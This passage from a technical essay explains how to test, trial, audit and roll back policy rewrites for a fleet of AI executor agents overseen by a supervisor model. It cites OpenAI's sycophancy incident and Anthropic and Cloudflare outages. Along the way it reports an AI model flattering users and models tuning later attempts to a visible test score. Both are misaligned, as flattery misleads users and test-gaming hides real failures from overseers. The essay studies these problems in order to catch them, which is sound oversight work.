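An average score can hide new failures, so the owner should also count how many cases the rewrite fixes and how many it breaks. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) bases its release test on these two counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed one rewrite at a time. On a set of tool-use tasks, the first rewrite fixed 38 cases and broke 4, and the system accepted it. The third fixed 42 but broke 28, so the system rejected it, although it would have raised the average.

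| Arrangement | Score on unseen tasks | Working cases broken | Bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.2 | 3.1% | 0 |
| No release test | 35.0 | 14.8% | 4 |
| Judge can see the agent's instructions and code | 32.5 | 6.7% | 0 |

The release test prevented most of the breakage and lowered the average score by less than one point. The last row supports withholding the agent's design from the judge, since a judge told how the agent should work may overlook what it actually does. These experiments ran entirely offline, so they don't show how the released versions would have behaved with real users.

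The full method also passed 78.5% of the cases it had used for development, far above its score on unseen tasks. The owner should therefore keep some test cases hidden from the supervisor. Even reporting scores on those hidden cases can be risky. In *ReForge* (2026), a model that rewrites a video-streaming policy sees how its earlier attempts scored, so it can tune later attempts to the test. The owner would reduce this risk by telling the supervisor only whether a rewrite passed and by replacing the hidden cases from time to time.

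Changing the executor model requires the same tests as rewriting the policy. Zheng and colleagues found that rewrites developed with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's score on unseen tasks by 5.5 points but lowered a GLM model's score by 7.3 points.

Careful testing can miss a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding agent to keep most final responses to 100 words or fewer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of tests had found no harm. After users complained about quality, broader tests showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

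OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Offline tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The user trial had measured approval, which flattery increases. A fleet trial that measured only the escalation rate would have the same weakness, because overconfident executors escalate less often.

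### Why the escalation rule should wait

If the owner loosens the escalation rule while introducing a new policy, the supervisor checks fewer cases just when the executors are least proven.

Changing both together also makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a rewrite prevents 60 errors an hour, which saves $120. A lower threshold, released at the same time, avoids 200 escalations an hour but lets through 60 more errors, so it saves $20 in fees and costs $120. Total errors stay the same and fees fall by $20, so the release looks like a small success. If the owner tested the two changes in separate releases, they would keep the rewrite, reject the new threshold and save another $100 an hour.

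Anthropic had this difficulty in the spring of 2026, when three changes affected different groups of users on different schedules. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, which the company had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in feedback. OpenAI suspects that several changes to ChatGPT, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to cause the flattery.

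The checked tasks from the trial show whether the rewrite has shifted the executors' scores, and the owner can use their labels to refit the threshold. The owner can then try the new threshold on the same executors as a second release. If the rewrite lowers scores so much that these executors escalate nearly everything, the owner will have to refit the threshold on test cases before continuing the trial.

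### How many tasks a trial needs

Before the rewrite, 5.5% of the fleet's final results are wrong. The rewrite that only raises confidence increases this to 7.75%. To find out how many tasks reveal the difference, the owner has to choose two error rates for the trial itself. A common choice is 80% power, which means detecting a real rise of this size four times in five, and a 5% significance level, which means reporting a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The number of checked tasks in each group is then about

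7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²,

where a and b are the two error rates. With a = 0.055 and b = 0.0775, this gives about 1,900. Ten trial executors complete 300 tasks an hour, so they need a little over six hours. The owner also checks 1,900 random tasks from the other 190 executors over the same period.

| Rise in errors | Checked tasks in each group | Time with ten trial executors |
|---|---|---|
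| 5.5% to 10% | 550 | Under 2 hours |
| 5.5% to 7.75% | 1,900 | 6.4 hours |
| 5.5% to 6.5% | 8,900 | 30 hours |
| 5.5% to 6% | 34,000 | Almost 5 days |

In those 6.4 hours, the bad rewrite would cause about 43 extra errors on ten executors, compared with about 860 on the whole fleet. The ten executors and the comparison group should receive the same mix of work, preferably by random assignment. If the ten executors all serve one customer whose tasks are easy, the comparison could hide the harm.

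Checking the results every hour and stopping at the first significant difference would produce too many false alarms. The owner can wait until the planned number of tasks is finished or use a test designed for repeated checks, like the betting test in BARGAIN. A separate emergency limit, such as ten errors in the first 50 results, can stop the trial sooner. At the old error rate, that many errors or more would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials.

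Comparing the two policies on the same tasks takes far fewer checks. In shadow mode, the new policy runs beside the old one, but only the old one's results take effect. The rewrite that raises confidence changes what happens to 5% of tasks, or about 40 of every 800. On those 40, the new policy would be wrong about 20 times and the old one about twice, so checking only those tasks would reveal the problem. A real rewrite would probably change many more answers, but the owner could still skip the tasks on which both versions agree.

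Shadow mode can also reveal faults that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments with agents that control robots, shadow mode revealed an average of 17 extra cases of drift from the rules and 8 of unstable retries per run. But shadow mode can't show the consequences of actions that the new policy never takes, so a live trial is still necessary.

### Rare, severe errors

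Suppose a rewrite sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, and each error costs $5,000. Across the fleet, these errors would cost an average of $3,000 an hour, more than four times the fleet's normal cost of $720. Yet there is an 83% chance that the 1,900 trial tasks would include no such error. The owner would need about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take ten executors 100 hours.

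The whole fleet would complete 30,000 tasks in five hours and make three of these errors on average. A wider release would therefore reveal the problem sooner, but only by causing the harm the trial was meant to prevent.

Targeted checks work better against such errors. The owner can write test cases for the most harmful mistakes and have a validator compare each account number with the customer's record. The owner can also require the supervisor or a person to approve every large payment while the policy is new. A staged release alone can miss a fault, as it did before Google's outage, when the new code reached every region without running the faulty part.

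Expanding the release in steps exposes the rewrite to more unusual cases before the whole fleet depends on it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which would also cover daytime and overnight work. The commercial assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) expanded by region and language after a small trial. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that some of the company's systems now send updates to non-paying customers first. A fleet owner could similarly start with work where errors do little harm, but would still need to test the rewrite separately on work where they do more.

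### Auditing the cases that executors keep

Checking a sample of the cases that executors did not escalate is the only direct way to measure silent errors. These audits should continue after the trial, since the work may change even if the policy stays the same.

The sample should be random. Checking only results that scored just above the threshold would find more errors per check but miss confident mistakes. In the earlier example, 4,200 of the fleet's 5,400 kept tasks scored 0.98, and 200 of the 300 silent errors were among them. An audit of only the other 1,200 tasks would miss all 200.

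If an audit finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. When the rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So if 500 checks find no errors, the rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. If they find one error, that limit rises to about 0.95%.

The limit assumes that the checker notices every error. The owner can test this by planting known errors in the sample. If the checker catches 80% of them, the limit supported by a clean audit of 500 rises from 0.6% to 0.75% (0.6% divided by 0.8). The supervisor is a poor checker because it may approve mistakes it taught the executors.

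The fleet's silent error rate is about 5.6%, so 500 checks would find about 28 errors and place the true rate roughly between 4% and 8%. At 50 cents a check, the price from the earlier script example, 500 checks a day would cost $250, which is under 2% of the fleet's daily cost, but would be too few to detect a small change quickly.

Heavier sampling makes sense where errors do more harm. Suppose large payments are 1% of the kept tasks. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about five of them, so the owner checks 250 large payments and 250 other tasks instead. If 5 of the large payments and 15 of the others are wrong, weighting each group's error rate by its share of the kept tasks gives an overall error rate of 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 6%, or about 6%. Pooling the two samples would understate it at 20/500, or 4%.

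### Four figures to watch together

The owner needs to read the escalation rate alongside silent errors, supervisor corrections and waiting time. Silent errors are measured here as a share of kept cases. Supervisor corrections are the share of escalated cases in which the supervisor changes the executor's answer, about half in the fleet.

| Escalation rate | Silent errors | Supervisor corrections | Waiting time | Likely explanation |
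|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Falls | Executors have learned to handle more cases |
| Falls | Rise | Steady | Falls | Executors have become overconfident |
| Rises | Steady | Fall | Rises | Scores are too low, causing needless escalations |
| Rises | Rise | Steady or rise | Rises | The work is harder or the policy is worse |
| Steady | Steady | Fall | Steady or falls | The supervisor may be approving answers too readily |
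| Steady | Steady | Steady | Rises | The supervisor is slower or escalations arrive in bursts |

The first two rows differ only in silent errors. The other explanations are starting points for investigation, since several things can change at once. For example, an audit of some escalated cases would show whether the supervisor has stopped correcting mistakes.

During a trial, the owner can compare the first three figures between the two groups of executors. This doesn't work for waiting time because both groups share the supervisor's queue, so if the trial executors escalate more, everyone waits longer. The owner should instead compare waiting time during the trial with waiting time at similar hours on previous days.

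### Going back to the old policy

The simplest way to reverse a rewrite is to have every executor switch back to an old policy it has stored. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring a model along with everything it depends on. For an executor, this includes its threshold, its score calibration and any scripts named in its instructions.

How long a reversal takes depends on what changed. OpenAI quickly reduced ChatGPT's flattery by editing its instructions, but restoring the previous model took about 24 hours. The old policy may also work badly if the new one has changed the situation. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, rollback succeeded in only 78% of attempts when the robots' sensors were noisy, though each of the five runs had 12 attempts. Owners should therefore practise reversing a rewrite before they need to.

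The controls for restoring an old policy should not depend on the system that has failed, so a fleet owner should be able to use them without going through the supervisor. During Cloudflare's outages, security systems kept staff from reaching some of the tools they needed, and some customers couldn't log in to change their settings. Executors that all restart at once could also overload a shared database, as Google's programs did, or send the supervisor hundreds of questions at the same time. Restarting them in small groups would prevent this.

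Reversing a policy doesn't undo what the executors have already done. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task that should have removed only internet addresses awaiting deletion. Because of a bug in its request, the task received the full list of addresses and began deleting them all. It worked through the list gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks. Recovery then took more than four hours because engineers had to restore deleted settings.

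An executor's log should therefore record which policy version the executor used for each task and what it changed. After a bad rewrite, the owner can use the log to find and correct the affected payments. Cloudflare also plans to stop changes automatically when they happen too fast or too broadly. A similar limit on payments or deletions could reduce the damage from a faulty policy before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

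### The cost of waiting and urgent fixes

A slow release leaves known faults in place for longer. The good rewrite described earlier saves the fleet $48 an hour, so keeping it from 95% of the executors for 6.4 hours costs about $290. Checking 3,800 tasks adds $1,900, which brings the cost of the trial to about $2,200. The bad rewrite costs $240 an hour, or about $40,000 if nobody notices for a week. A trial that catches 80% of such rewrites pays for itself if more than about 7% of rewrites are that bad. The cheaper comparison in shadow mode would pay for itself even if bad rewrites were much rarer.

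These calculations change when the fleet is already failing. If every task fails, the fleet loses $12,000 an hour, and a six-hour trial of the repair would cost about $70,000. The owner should first restore the old policy, which has worked before. If it no longer works, perhaps because a bank has changed its payment format, the owner can try the repair on ten executors for ten minutes. That would produce 50 tasks, enough to detect a total failure but not a small rise in errors.

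Urgent fixes need a separate path with strict limits on what it can change. In December 2025, Cloudflare engineers gradually released a change to protect customers from a serious security flaw, then found that it didn't work with an internal testing tool. They turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug that had gone unnoticed because nobody had ever used that off-switch on a rule of that type. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

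The second change looked harmless and was not urgent, so it could have gone through the gradual system too. An owner should reserve the fast path for changes that can't wait, preferably tested reversals and simple restrictions such as stopping all payments. Waymo's ability to alert its whole fleet to a blackout shows why a fast path is useful, but a wrong alert would spread just as fast.

Cloudflare now releases configuration changes in stages, with automatic reversal. If its software can't read a new file, the software keeps using the last good one. The company also created backup access to 18 key services and held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. A drill for a fleet could include restoring the old policy while the supervisor is unavailable. After a real emergency, the owner should run the full set of tests on the urgent fix and replace it if it fails.
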